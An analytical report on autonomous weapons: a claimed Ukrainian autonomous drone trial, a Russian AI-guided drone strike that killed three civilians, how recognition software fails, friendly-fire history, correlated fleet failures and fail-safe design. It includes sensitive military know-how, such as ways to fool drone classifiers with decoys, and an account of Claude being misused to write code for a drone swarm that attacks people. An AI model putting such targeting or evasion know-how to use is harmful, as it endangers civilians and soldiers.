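The trial became public in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described it to New Scientist. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with an autonomous "Terminator Mode" switched on. They searched a set area and attacked the targets they found, with no link to an operator and without sending back video. Soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

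Nobody watched the attacks, so the claim that the drones killed the men is an inference. Artillery or piloted drones could have killed them, since both were in constant use on that front. Footage of the area from just before the trial could rule out earlier deaths, but none is public.

According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that his present company took no part in the trial but that he knew of it first-hand. He also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to loosen its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only at the final step. The journal writes that he "confirmed" the killings, but the German broadcaster ntv more accurately called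 them a claim, since the account so far depends on one man.

Even if the account is right, it does not show how well the drones worked. Several may have struck the same truck, and the others may have crashed or found nothing. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots, and that such a mission risks hitting friendly troops or civilians. If a drone had attacked a Ukrainian patrol, it would have transmitted nothing to show the mistake.

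The trial remained a single test. An academic quoted by Tom's Hardware concluded that it must have shown that keeping people involved is more effective. That may be true, but Ukraine's rules and the danger to its own troops could also explain why it was not repeated.

A drone programmed to attack everything in an area hardly needs to classify what it sees. As with a minefield, the main safeguard is choosing where to use it. But unlike a mine, which stays where soldiers put it, a drone has to find the right area by itself. If its navigation is off by 500 meters, it may search a friendly trench and attack the soldiers there even though its target detection works perfectly.

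### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone was a Molniya, a small, cheap fixed-wing aircraft. Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, relayed the first official account on the evening of July 6. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said a drone had hit the grounds of a gas station and damaged cars there. Two people were dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

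The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published Ukrainian investigators' findings on August 24. According to the summary in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone to that gas station, where its software, reportedly trained to recognize propane tanks, was supposed to pick the final target. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded.

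Tu.no's Norwegian article *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall and that its debris killed the three. Fedorov instead said the drone hit the station's grounds, but the two accounts could both be true if the building stood at the edge of the site and the blast and debris reached the cars.

### Navigation, target choice and the order to attack

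Three things contributed to the deaths: people decided to attack a gas station in a city, software was supposed to choose a tank within it, and the drone hit a building on the way. Only the collision was a failure of the machine.

The crash was a navigation failure if the investigators are right. The drone carried stored pictures of the terrain, which it could compare with its camera's view to stay on course without satellite signals. This method locates the drone over the ground but does not necessarily detect a wall ahead. A fixed-wing drone also cannot hover while its software works out a new path. Wind, damage or a weak battery could have caused the same crash.

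Misidentification is also possible. If the software mistook something on the building for a propane tank, it would have steered the drone into the wall to hit it, and the wreckage might have looked much the same. To determine which happened, investigators would need the drone's last camera images and the labels its software assigned to them.

Better navigation would probably not have saved the victims. At least 11 people were close enough to be killed or injured, and a drone that reached a propane tank could have set off a larger explosion. A human pilot might have avoided the wall and hit the station instead. The decision to attack the site therefore explains more of the harm than the crash or the software's choice of tank, and Russia did not need autonomous drones to make that decision. УНН's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports that another drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia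 three days later, killing one person and injuring three, but does not describe that drone as autonomous.

This division of work also makes the label "fully autonomous" in the headline of *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) open to dispute. The drone could be called semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, because the operators selected the gas station and left only the aiming point to the software. That argument would fail if the software was free to attack any propane tank it saw, including one in a yard down the road. The investigators have not described how tightly the operators confined the search.

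### What investigators could learn from the wreckage

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the fullest list of the physical evidence. The investigators examined several Molniya drones that had reached the city, including some that failed to explode.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering the drones by radio | A drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need an antenna either |
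| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer | The drone could analyze images in flight | The computer might have been used only for navigation |
| Unencrypted pictures of terrain | The drone could find its way by camera | Why it hit the building |
| Readable code listing kinds of target | Engineers had prepared the software to recognize and attack certain objects | Which object, if any, the software had selected on July 6 |

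The code is the strongest evidence that software was meant to choose targets, because the other findings would also fit a drone that flew to a programmed point. Investigators would probably have noticed the spool for a fiber-optic cable, which some drones in this war trail instead of using an antenna.

Without the code, a Jetson Orin module is weak evidence that a drone chose its own targets. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its module, which costs a few hundred dollars and has many civilian uses, according to The Insider. The company said it does not sell the module in Russia but cannot track what resellers do with it. Ukrainian intelligence had found the same type of module in a Russian cruise missile.

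The largest gap in the evidence concerns the drone that killed the three civilians. Meduza notes that its wreckage does not appear in The New York Times article, whose reporters photographed modules from two other drones. According to Tu.no, the chips that Ukraine analyzed came from drones that had not exploded. The conclusion about the fatal drone therefore rests partly on its similarity to others. This inference is reasonable if the drones were built alike and flew in the same group, but examining the others would not reveal a wrong setting or a different software version in the fatal drone.

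Reading the code also has limits. Investigators can see from a list of categories what the engineers wanted the software to find, but not what it had learned to find, because that is spread over millions of numerical settings that nobody can read like ordinary instructions. A better test would be to run an intact module on pictures of gas stations, parked tankers and apartment buildings and record what it selected. Ukraine has not published such a test.

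The investigators work for one side in the war, and outsiders have not examined all of the evidence, but the physical evidence is much stronger than for the Bakhmut trial. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. According to Meduza, Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea, and nobody has reported deaths from them.

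### A Russian drone swarm built with Claude

Developers can now use a commercial AI model to write much of the software for such a drone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Russia that used Claude, the company's AI model, to write and test code for a swarm of exploding drones. Anthropic thinks they were probably freelancers rather than a state body. They began in mid-May 2026 and hid their location by routing traffic through rented servers.

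The design used a small language model on board each drone to decide whether to attack, observe or return. Other software steered the drone toward its target by camera and gave the command to detonate. The drone could select a target and detonate without a person's approval, and one of its target classes was "person." The developers trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, divided its classes into "enemy" and "friendly," and listed Russian systems as friendly.

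A friendly list has the same weakness as IFF, because a vehicle that the software does not recognize as Russian may be a Russian vehicle that has been burned, covered in netting or fitted with a homemade anti-drone cage. Both armies also use Soviet-designed tanks, which often cannot be distinguished by shape alone. The "person" class is even more dangerous, because a classifier that finds people with perfect accuracy does not necessarily distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or a fighting soldier from a surrendering one.

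Anthropic observed the group loading low-level code onto real circuit boards and running simulations, but does not report that the swarm flew in combat. Nor does it mention the Molniya or the Zaporizhzhia attack in its account of the swarm. The tests in Zaporizhzhia and the group's work with Claude both began in May, but that is not evidence of a connection. The group claimed to have money from Russia's defense ministry and two state technology programs, but Anthropic could not verify this claim. Anthropic banned the accounts, but could not delete code the developers had already saved.

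### How learned recognition fails

A programmer cannot write down every way a propane tank might look to a camera, so engineers give the software thousands of labeled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts the software's settings until its answers match the labels. The software may then rely on an irrelevant feature, like the weather in the story about the pictures of military tanks.

Image-recognition software is usually less accurate on pictures that differ from those used to train it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained software to identify animals photographed by automatic cameras. On pictures cropped closely around the animals, the software was wrong 8 percent of the time at locations it had seen in training and 20 percent at new ones. The species were the same, but the light, plants and camera angles had changed. A drone trained on summer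 footage is likewise likely to make more errors after snowfall.

Newer software handles strange images better. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li and colleagues distorted pictures in six ways chosen to be unlike anything in the large sets of web images now used for training. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, although the distortions still caused other models serious trouble. This weakens the claim that people always handle strange images better than software. However, the largest models may be too slow for a drone's computer, and an observer in a laboratory cannot fly around an object to see it from another side.

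**Misleading background cues.** Most pictures of one kind of object also share a kind of background. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built an extreme case by pasting water birds mostly onto pictures of water, and land birds mostly onto pictures of land. The standard software they trained was right 97 percent of the time on average but only 60 percent of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background, so the average score alone would have hidden the problem. Software trained on propane tanks at gas stations could similarly learn to respond to the pumps and canopy, and then select a car parked under the canopy.

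Much larger models also make this error. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang and colleagues collected 124 kinds of misleading association from questions about pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The best of the 15 models they tested scored only 37 percent. Further training on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78 percent. Because they started from known mistakes, these scores do not indicate how often models fail on ordinary pictures. The results do show that training on a vast range of images had not removed the problem, and that engineers can reduce it once they know which cues are misleading.

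An enemy can deliberately create conditions that a recognition system wasn't trained on. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a test in which engineers spent days teaching a robot's camera system to recognize approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight succeeded because the engineers had trained the system on people walking, and none of the Marines looked like that.

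Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published methods of deceiving traffic-sign recognition on commercial cars. Some worked every time against particular functions, but most did much worse than the original research suggested. One likely reason is that many cars remember a sign after detecting it, so someone who wants to hide a sign has to fool the camera continuously. Such a memory would have helped Uber's test car, which discarded its record of Elaine Herzberg's path whenever it reclassified her. But memory could also make a decoy more effective, because the decoy would need to fool the software only briefly.

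Drones are easier to deceive when the enemy has access to their software. The unencrypted modules from Zaporizhzhia could help Ukraine find out which shapes the drones attack and build cheap decoys with those shapes away from people. Russia has the same reason to study Ukrainian drone software. In a separate case, Anthropic found that hackers it links to Russian espionage had stolen the development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how it was built.

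**Overconfident scores.** Engineers might hope that a drone would hold back whenever its software was unsure. But many classifiers have to divide 100 percent among the classes they know, even when an object belongs to none of them. They first give each class a raw score *z*, and then calculate its share as

*e*^*z* / (the sum of *e*^*z* over all classes).

Suppose the software knows only propane tanks, cars and people, and its camera sees a water heater, which it has never encountered. If the raw scores are 5, 1 and 0, the share for "propane tank" is

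148.4 / (148.4 + 2.7 + 1) ≈ 98%.

The figure means that the object looks far more like a propane tank than like a car or a person, not that there is a 98 percent chance it is a propane tank. A rule that permits attacks above 95 percent would allow this attack.

Engineers can correct some of this overconfidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues divided all the raw scores by a constant chosen using test pictures. In one of their networks, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 17 percentage points to about 1. Dividing the scores in the example by 2.5 would lower the share for "propane tank" from 98 to 75 percent, and the drone would not attack. But the right constant depends on the test pictures, so the corrected score can be wrong again if the battlefield looks different. The correction also leaves the order of the classes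 unchanged, so "propane tank" is still the software's first choice.

Searching makes any remaining errors more important. A drone that examines many objects has many chances to make a mistake. If its software wrongly accepts a share *p* of harmless objects, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among *n* harmless objects is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a drone has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each harmless object for a target, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among 100 such objects is 63 percent. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, it is almost 10 percent. A loitering munition that dives at the first object that scores above its recognition threshold may therefore attack something harmless before it reaches a real target. Operators can reduce this risk by confining the search to a small area with few other objects, so a known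 military depot is a more suitable destination than a city gas station.

### Boats and drones that failed in American tests

The United States has also had well-documented failures since 2025, though these occurred in trials, not in attacks on people. Most involved control and navigation, like the crash in Zaporizhzhia, rather than target recognition.

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat ran into its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water beyond. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported in August that the boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks before the collision, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. The captain was thrown into the sea but survived.

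Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris said it stood by the safety of its product. Two programs that each work as specified can still contribute to an accident if they misinterpret each other's messages.

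In another Navy test off California, in May 2025, more than a dozen boats running software from Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, rejected their commands and stopped, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that November. The boats were programmed to stop after a fault, but this left them adrift as a hazard to other vessels, and sailors warned that such failures could kill people. The Journal also reported that an Anduril drone designed to bring down other drones had started a 22-acre fire during a test in Oregon in August 2025.

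Anduril answered that it tests often and learns from what breaks, writing, "We do fail … a lot." This is a fair defense of failures in testing, since engineers learn little from a test that never exposes a fault, but it is less persuasive for weapons already in combat. The Journal reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using the Altius in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets.

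These reports do not give a failure rate, because neither the Navy nor the companies have published how many test runs succeeded. They also contain little information about target recognition. Testers can see when a boat stops or hits its neighbor, but a drone may fly perfectly even if its software labels a water heater as a propane tank. Testers will notice that error only if they compare the label with the actual object.

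## Errors by people and errors by autonomous weapons compared

A drone that mistakes one harmless object in a hundred for a target may be better or worse than the soldier it replaces. Judging it requires some measure of how often people make the same mistakes, since trained pilots have also destroyed friendly aircraft in daylight with working radars.

### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

On the clear morning of April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. American and allied fighters had kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area for three years to protect the Kurds who lived there. The pilots had about eight minutes between first radar contact and the first missile, far longer than the Patriot crew had before it shot down a British Tornado in 2003, but the several checks they tried all failed.

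The helicopters answered the unencrypted IFF query with the code for flights outside the zone, because nobody had told the Army crews that a different code applied inside it. The encrypted query produced at most a momentary reply, which investigators never fully explained. The fighter pilots also reported their contacts to an E-3 radar aircraft. Its crew had spoken to the helicopters that morning and marked them as friendly, but did not warn the fighter pilots.

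The lead pilot then flew past at about 500 miles per hour and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two," meaning that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds.

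In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, traced the accident to "practical drift", in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Planners had written rules for units that depended closely on one another, but on most days the units barely affected each other, so each adapted the rules to its own work. Controllers on the E-3 let helicopters stay on one radio frequency instead of switching to the fighters' frequency inside the zone. Army helicopters routinely entered the zone before fighters had searched it for Iraqi aircraft, although the fighter pilots' orders indicated that nobody would. These habits did no harm until the fighters met the helicopters, and each crew assumed the others were following the written rules.

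Snook explains well how competent people could all contribute to the accident. But many organizations drift from their rules without killing anyone, so drift alone does not predict where an accident will happen.

An autonomous fighter might have made the same mistake, even though software does not drift from its instructions. If it had been programmed with the written rules, it could have treated any aircraft that arrived before the search as Iraqi, and the wrong IFF code would have seemed to confirm this. A data link that sent the E-3's friendly labels directly to the fighters would probably have saved the helicopters, whether a person or a computer controlled the missiles.

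### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM did not specify whether the missiles that hit the fighters came from the ground or from another aircraft.

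A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* quoted people familiar with the case who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. A former US Air Force pilot said the crews' survival suggested that the jets were hit from behind by heat-seeking missiles with small warheads. The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, but *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) describes that claim as uncorroborated.

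The former pilot was puzzled because the normal procedure should have protected the F-15Es. A fighter pilot first sends an IFF query, then tries to identify the aircraft by sight if there is no friendly reply. Even an aircraft that doesn't reply is not a target, he said, unless it shows hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so Kuwaiti pilots may have been expecting another attack.

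In June, three Iranian airmen claimed on state television that their low-level raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. CENTCOM's reference to Iranian aircraft makes such a raid plausible. But the airmen had a motive to take credit, and according to Binnie, they flew on the second day of the war, while the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third day, Kuwaiti time. Little official information has been added since. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause.

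Another American F-16 case followed on December 4, when a jet went down near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot survived. It was unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). In its statement, CENTCOM did not identify the other aircraft or say whether it had a crew, so it is too early to count this loss as a human error.

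### Why friendly-fire rates vary

The historian Charles Shrader estimated in *Amicicide* (1982) that friendly fire caused less than 2 percent of casualties in modern battles. In the 1991 Gulf War it caused about 24 percent of American battle deaths, 35 out of just under 150. The share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed only about 110 Americans. If they had killed 1,000, the same 35 deaths would have been about 3 percent of the total.

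Investigators also recognized more of the cases in 1991 because American tank rounds left traces of depleted uranium in the vehicles they hit, and Iraq had no such ammunition. Shrader's figure is probably too low, because armies in earlier wars usually assumed that the enemy had killed a soldier hit by a shell fragment. An Army medical team that examined casualties on the Pacific island of Bougainville in 1944 attributed about 16 percent of the deaths to American fire, according to *Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

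The choice of denominator can change a rate even more. The table uses the figures for the Patriots in 2003 and the Congressional Research Service's list of American aircraft lost or damaged in the war with Iran, which includes drones and aircraft hit on the ground.

| Friendly-fire losses | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 F-15Es, 2026 | 81 aircraft lost or damaged by early October | 4% |
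| 3 F-15Es, 2026 | 5 crewed fighters and attack jets destroyed by early October | 60% |
| 2 jets hit by Patriots, 2003 | 11 Patriot engagements | 18% |
| 2 jets hit by Patriots, 2003 | 41,000 coalition sorties | 0.005% |

Army investigators called the 18 percent rate "unacceptable," according to CNAS. The rate per sortie looks much better, although both rates describe the same two shootdowns. The 18 percent rate is more useful for deciding how far to trust a Patriot launch, while the rate per sortie is more useful to a pilot estimating the danger of a flight.

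Future rates of friendly fire may be harder to calculate. Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" in its official terminology. The new term could also describe a mistaken attack on a civilian truck, so it does not show whether the victims were friendly forces.

### The case that machines could make fewer errors

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually fight more carefully than soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait for better information even at the risk of being destroyed. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also expected robots to avoid scenario fulfillment, the tendency to interpret new information to fit what one already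 believes, which may have led the Vincennes's sailors to report a dive that never happened.

CNA has given this view more practical support. Its analyst Larry Lewis had earlier studied incidents in which American forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan and attributed about half of them to misidentification. He recommends "tactical patience" because more time and better sensors could prevent some of those mistakes.

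Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, argues that the most commonly feared problems with autonomous weapons pose little real risk of civilian casualties or friendly fire. In his view, critics misjudge the current technology or overlook the larger process through which armed forces plan and control attacks. He compares these critics to the BP chief executive who required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking, and who had been in charge for three years when the company's Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded.

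Lewis found that the dangers people usually mention pose little risk, but he warned about others, including weak testing and institutions that are poorly prepared to use the weapons. He also worried that AI could make it harder to see why a force had chosen a target, as in "signature strikes," which hit unidentified people because their behavior matches a pattern. His paper gives reasons to expect fewer errors, but armed forces had too little experience with autonomous weapons in 2018 for him to compare error rates.

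Remotely piloted drones provide a partial test of the argument about fear. Their pilots are in no physical danger and can often watch a target for hours. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, an advocate for civilians in war, reported in 2013 that drone strikes in Afghanistan had been about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft. This suggests that removing the crew from danger did not guarantee fewer mistakes. However, the data covered about a year, and the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of danger.

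These drones also show that an armed force can get some of the benefits Arkin describes without giving up human approval. Paul Scharre makes a similar point in his CNAS paper using C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its computer marks the sky around friendly aircraft as off limits. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The computer is better at tracking every aircraft at once, and the operator may notice a problem that its programmers did not foresee. Arkin's argument is stronger where jamming cuts the radio link, because a remote operator can no longer approve anything.

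### Scharre's argument about repeated errors

Scharre accepts that people make mistakes and that an autonomous weapon might make fewer. He is more concerned about how much damage a faulty weapon can do before someone stops it, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, speed and range, and on how long people take to notice a failure and respond. Because a single failure can do so much damage, rare failures can be worse overall than common but smaller ones.

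He compares three weapons that attack radars, assuming that they all use the same seeker and that it mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a place its crew chose, so it has little opportunity to find the wrong radar. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. It can still hit only one target, but its crew may be unable to recall it. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could fly for 8 to 24 hours and attack one friendly radar after another until it ran out of ammunition. A person who had to approve each attack could stop the drone after the first mistake.

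Scharre also worries that identical weapons have identical faults. He cites eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment. Soldiers differ in experience and judgment, so he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake at once.

A person can also notice something that a weapon's instructions don't cover. In April 1999, an American F-15E crew used a guided weapon's camera to steer it toward the supposed position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. A drone could have done the same only if its engineers had designed it to recognize and avoid churches.

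Supporters of autonomy can reply that people's errors are less independent than Scharre suggests. Soldiers learn from the same manuals and look at the same displays. By 2003, the Army had trained all its Patriot crews to trust the system. A software fault that affected IFF on the USS Gettysburg also existed on other ships. If one Kuwaiti pilot did shoot down all three F-15Es, he made the same error three times before anyone stopped him. But he could carry only a limited number of missiles, and his belief about those jets would not automatically have spread to pilots elsewhere.

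Human supervision also works only when there is enough time. Scharre himself notes that in fast chess, with 30 to 60 seconds per move, a human partner adds nothing to a computer and may introduce errors. The Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's airmen had about a minute to decide. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly jets, because the conditions behind the Tornado loss could easily have recurred. That is plausible, although tighter human control after that loss did not prevent the F/A-18 from being shot down.

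Autonomous weapons on opposite sides could also react to each other faster than either side's commanders can follow. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down nearly 10 percent within minutes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but nobody has the authority to halt a battle in the same way.

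### A thousand drones with one shared flaw

The same average error rate can describe two very different fleets. Suppose that an army sends 1,000 drones on each mission, and that a failure means attacking a friendly vehicle. In fleet A, each drone has a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. In fleet B, a shared software flaw makes every drone fail on 1 percent of missions, perhaps when there is fresh snow, and none fails otherwise. The average number of failures per mission is

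fleet A: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

fleet B: 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10.

Fleet A has more than 20 failures on fewer than 2 missions in 1,000. Its commander can expect around ten mistaken attacks per mission and decide whether the mission justifies them. Fleet B usually makes no mistaken attacks, but on one mission in 100 it makes 1,000, enough to destroy a large part of the army it was supposed to support.

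Real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* drones each have a chance *p* of failing, and the correlation between any two drones' failures is *r*, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)).

For 1,000 drones with a 1 percent failure rate, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 when *r*, the correlation between failures, is 0 and nearly 100 when *r* is 1. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10, so in a large fleet even a slight tendency to fail together makes bad missions much worse.

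Fleet B would also look safer in trials. After 50 missions, fleet A would have had about 500 failures, enough for engineers to estimate its error rate well. Fleet B would have a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing all 50 without a failure. Its trials would be most misleading if they all took place in summer.

The commander can reduce the harm from a shared flaw by launching fewer drones at once. If fleet B flies in ten waves of 100, and operators cancel the remaining waves when the whole first wave attacks friendly vehicles, the average falls from ten failures per mission to one. This works only if the operators can see what the first wave hit before they launch the second. It would barely help fleet A, because that fleet's failures are scattered across all the waves.

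The table compares a pilot's mistake with several failures of autonomous or homing weapons.

| Failure | Speed | Scale | Chance of recall | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot misidentifies an aircraft | Seconds to minutes | Usually one or a few aircraft | Good until launch, usually poor afterward | Slow, because each pilot needs training |
| Homing missile finds the wrong radar | Minutes | One target | Usually none | Crew can stop firing more missiles |
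| Loitering munition finds the wrong radar | Up to a few hours | One target anywhere in a wide area | Often none | Crew can stop launching, but those in flight continue |
| Autonomous drone with several missiles misidentifies targets | Hours | Several targets, until its ammunition runs out | Depends on the radio link | Engineers can correct the software after it lands |
| Shared flaw affects a fleet | Possibly all at once | Every drone that meets the trigger | Poor if the drones are already attacking | One update can correct every drone, once engineers find the flaw |

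Software has an advantage in the last column, because retraining thousands of people takes years and some of them will forget what they learned. But engineers can correct only a fault they know about, and a shared flaw may remain hidden until it has caused a disaster.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would give crews and machines the same job under the same conditions. Armed forces will probably use autonomous weapons first where civilians and friendly troops are scarce, such as underwater. A low error rate there would not show that the weapons were safer than pilots over Kuwait. The comparison should also include human-machine teams, because for many armed forces the alternative to an autonomous weapon would be a person working with a computer.

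To compare error rates, investigators would have to count every encounter in which a crew or weapon could have attacked a friendly or civilian object, including those in which it correctly held fire. Armed forces rarely record correct decisions to hold fire. Scharre shows why the count matters with a hypothetical weapon that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft in each encounter. In two million encounters, it would make about 200 such attacks. Investigators should also count the real threats that crews and weapons failed to stop, because a weapon could avoid friendly fire simply by never firing.

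Analysts would also need a record of the mission, the weather and the software version for each error. Without these, they could not tell fleet A from fleet B. Suppose that human crews mistakenly attack a friendly vehicle once in 20,000 encounters. To show with 95 percent confidence that drones do so no more often, testers would need about 60,000 encounters without a mistake, if the drones' errors were independent. A fleet of 1,000 drones could reach that number in 60 missions if each drone had one encounter per mission. But those missions would test for a flaw shared by the whole fleet only 60 times. If such a flaw made every drone fail on one mission in 20, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of going unnoticed.

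## Fail-safe design and testing for autonomous weapons

Designers cannot make an autonomous weapon safe by testing alone, because even 60,000 encounters without a failure could miss a flaw that a whole fleet shares. They also have to decide what the weapon should do when something goes wrong. A train can stop on its track, but a drone in flight has to come down somewhere, usually with its warhead still on board.

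### Safe states for a weapon in flight

Suppose that a loitering munition is 40 kilometers from its crew when its camera fails. Its designers could have programmed any of five responses.

| Response | Reasonably safe if | Whom it can endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep circling | The fault may clear before the fuel runs out | Troops who need the strike, and people below when the fuel is gone |
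| Return to the launch site | Navigation works and the warhead is disarmed | The launch crew |
| Explode in the air | Nobody is within reach of the fragments | People below and aircraft nearby |
| Dive at a spot that planners chose before launch | The drone can find the spot and it is still empty | Anyone who has moved there since |
| Disarm and crash | The disarming mechanism works | People under the drone or near the wreck |

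A planned crash site avoids the mistake of Cruise's robotaxi, because the drone does not have to assess the ground with a sensor that has just failed. The drone must still reach the site, however, and if its backup navigation drifts by 1 percent of the distance flown, a 40-kilometer flight will end 400 meters from the site, perhaps in a village instead of a field.

Disarming the warhead first makes most of the other responses less dangerous. A drone could be designed to burn out a part that its fuze needs, much as a fire destroys the weak link in a nuclear weapon. But an enemy who learned how to trigger this could disarm a whole fleet, so the always/never conflict applies here too.

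A drone has few options in its final dive. If it dives at 50 meters per second from 300 meters, it hits the ground in six seconds and can only steer toward another point within reach. The F-15E crew that noticed a church steeple in 1999 was lucky to have an empty field nearby to aim for instead.

Holding fire is a poor safe state for an air defense battery because it leaves the people the battery protects exposed. If an interceptor is already flying toward a doubtful target, destroying the interceptor before it arrives is usually the least harmful choice over open sea. Over a city, the fragments fall on residents, so the same missile may need different instructions on a ship than in a town.

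If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within its limits, the Department of Defense requires it to end the engagement or get operator input before continuing. The department's directive does not specify where the weapon should go after that.

### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

Designers can also reduce the harm from faults that the weapon does not detect. Suppose that a drone flies at 100 kilometers per hour and its camera covers a strip half a kilometer wide. There are two harmless vehicles per square kilometer, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a target. The expected number of mistakes per hour is

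100 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.1.

With the same software error rate throughout, a three-hour search would produce 0.3 mistakes on average, and a ten-minute search fewer than 0.02. If the operators also confine the drone to emptier ground, with one harmless vehicle per ten square kilometers, the average for a ten-minute search falls below 0.001.

A limit on the number of attacks stops a drone with several missiles from repeating a mistake, though it does not make the first mistake less likely. Limits on target type are less dependable because they rely on a classification that may be wrong. The Patriot crew's "weapons tight" order in 2003 also relied on classification.

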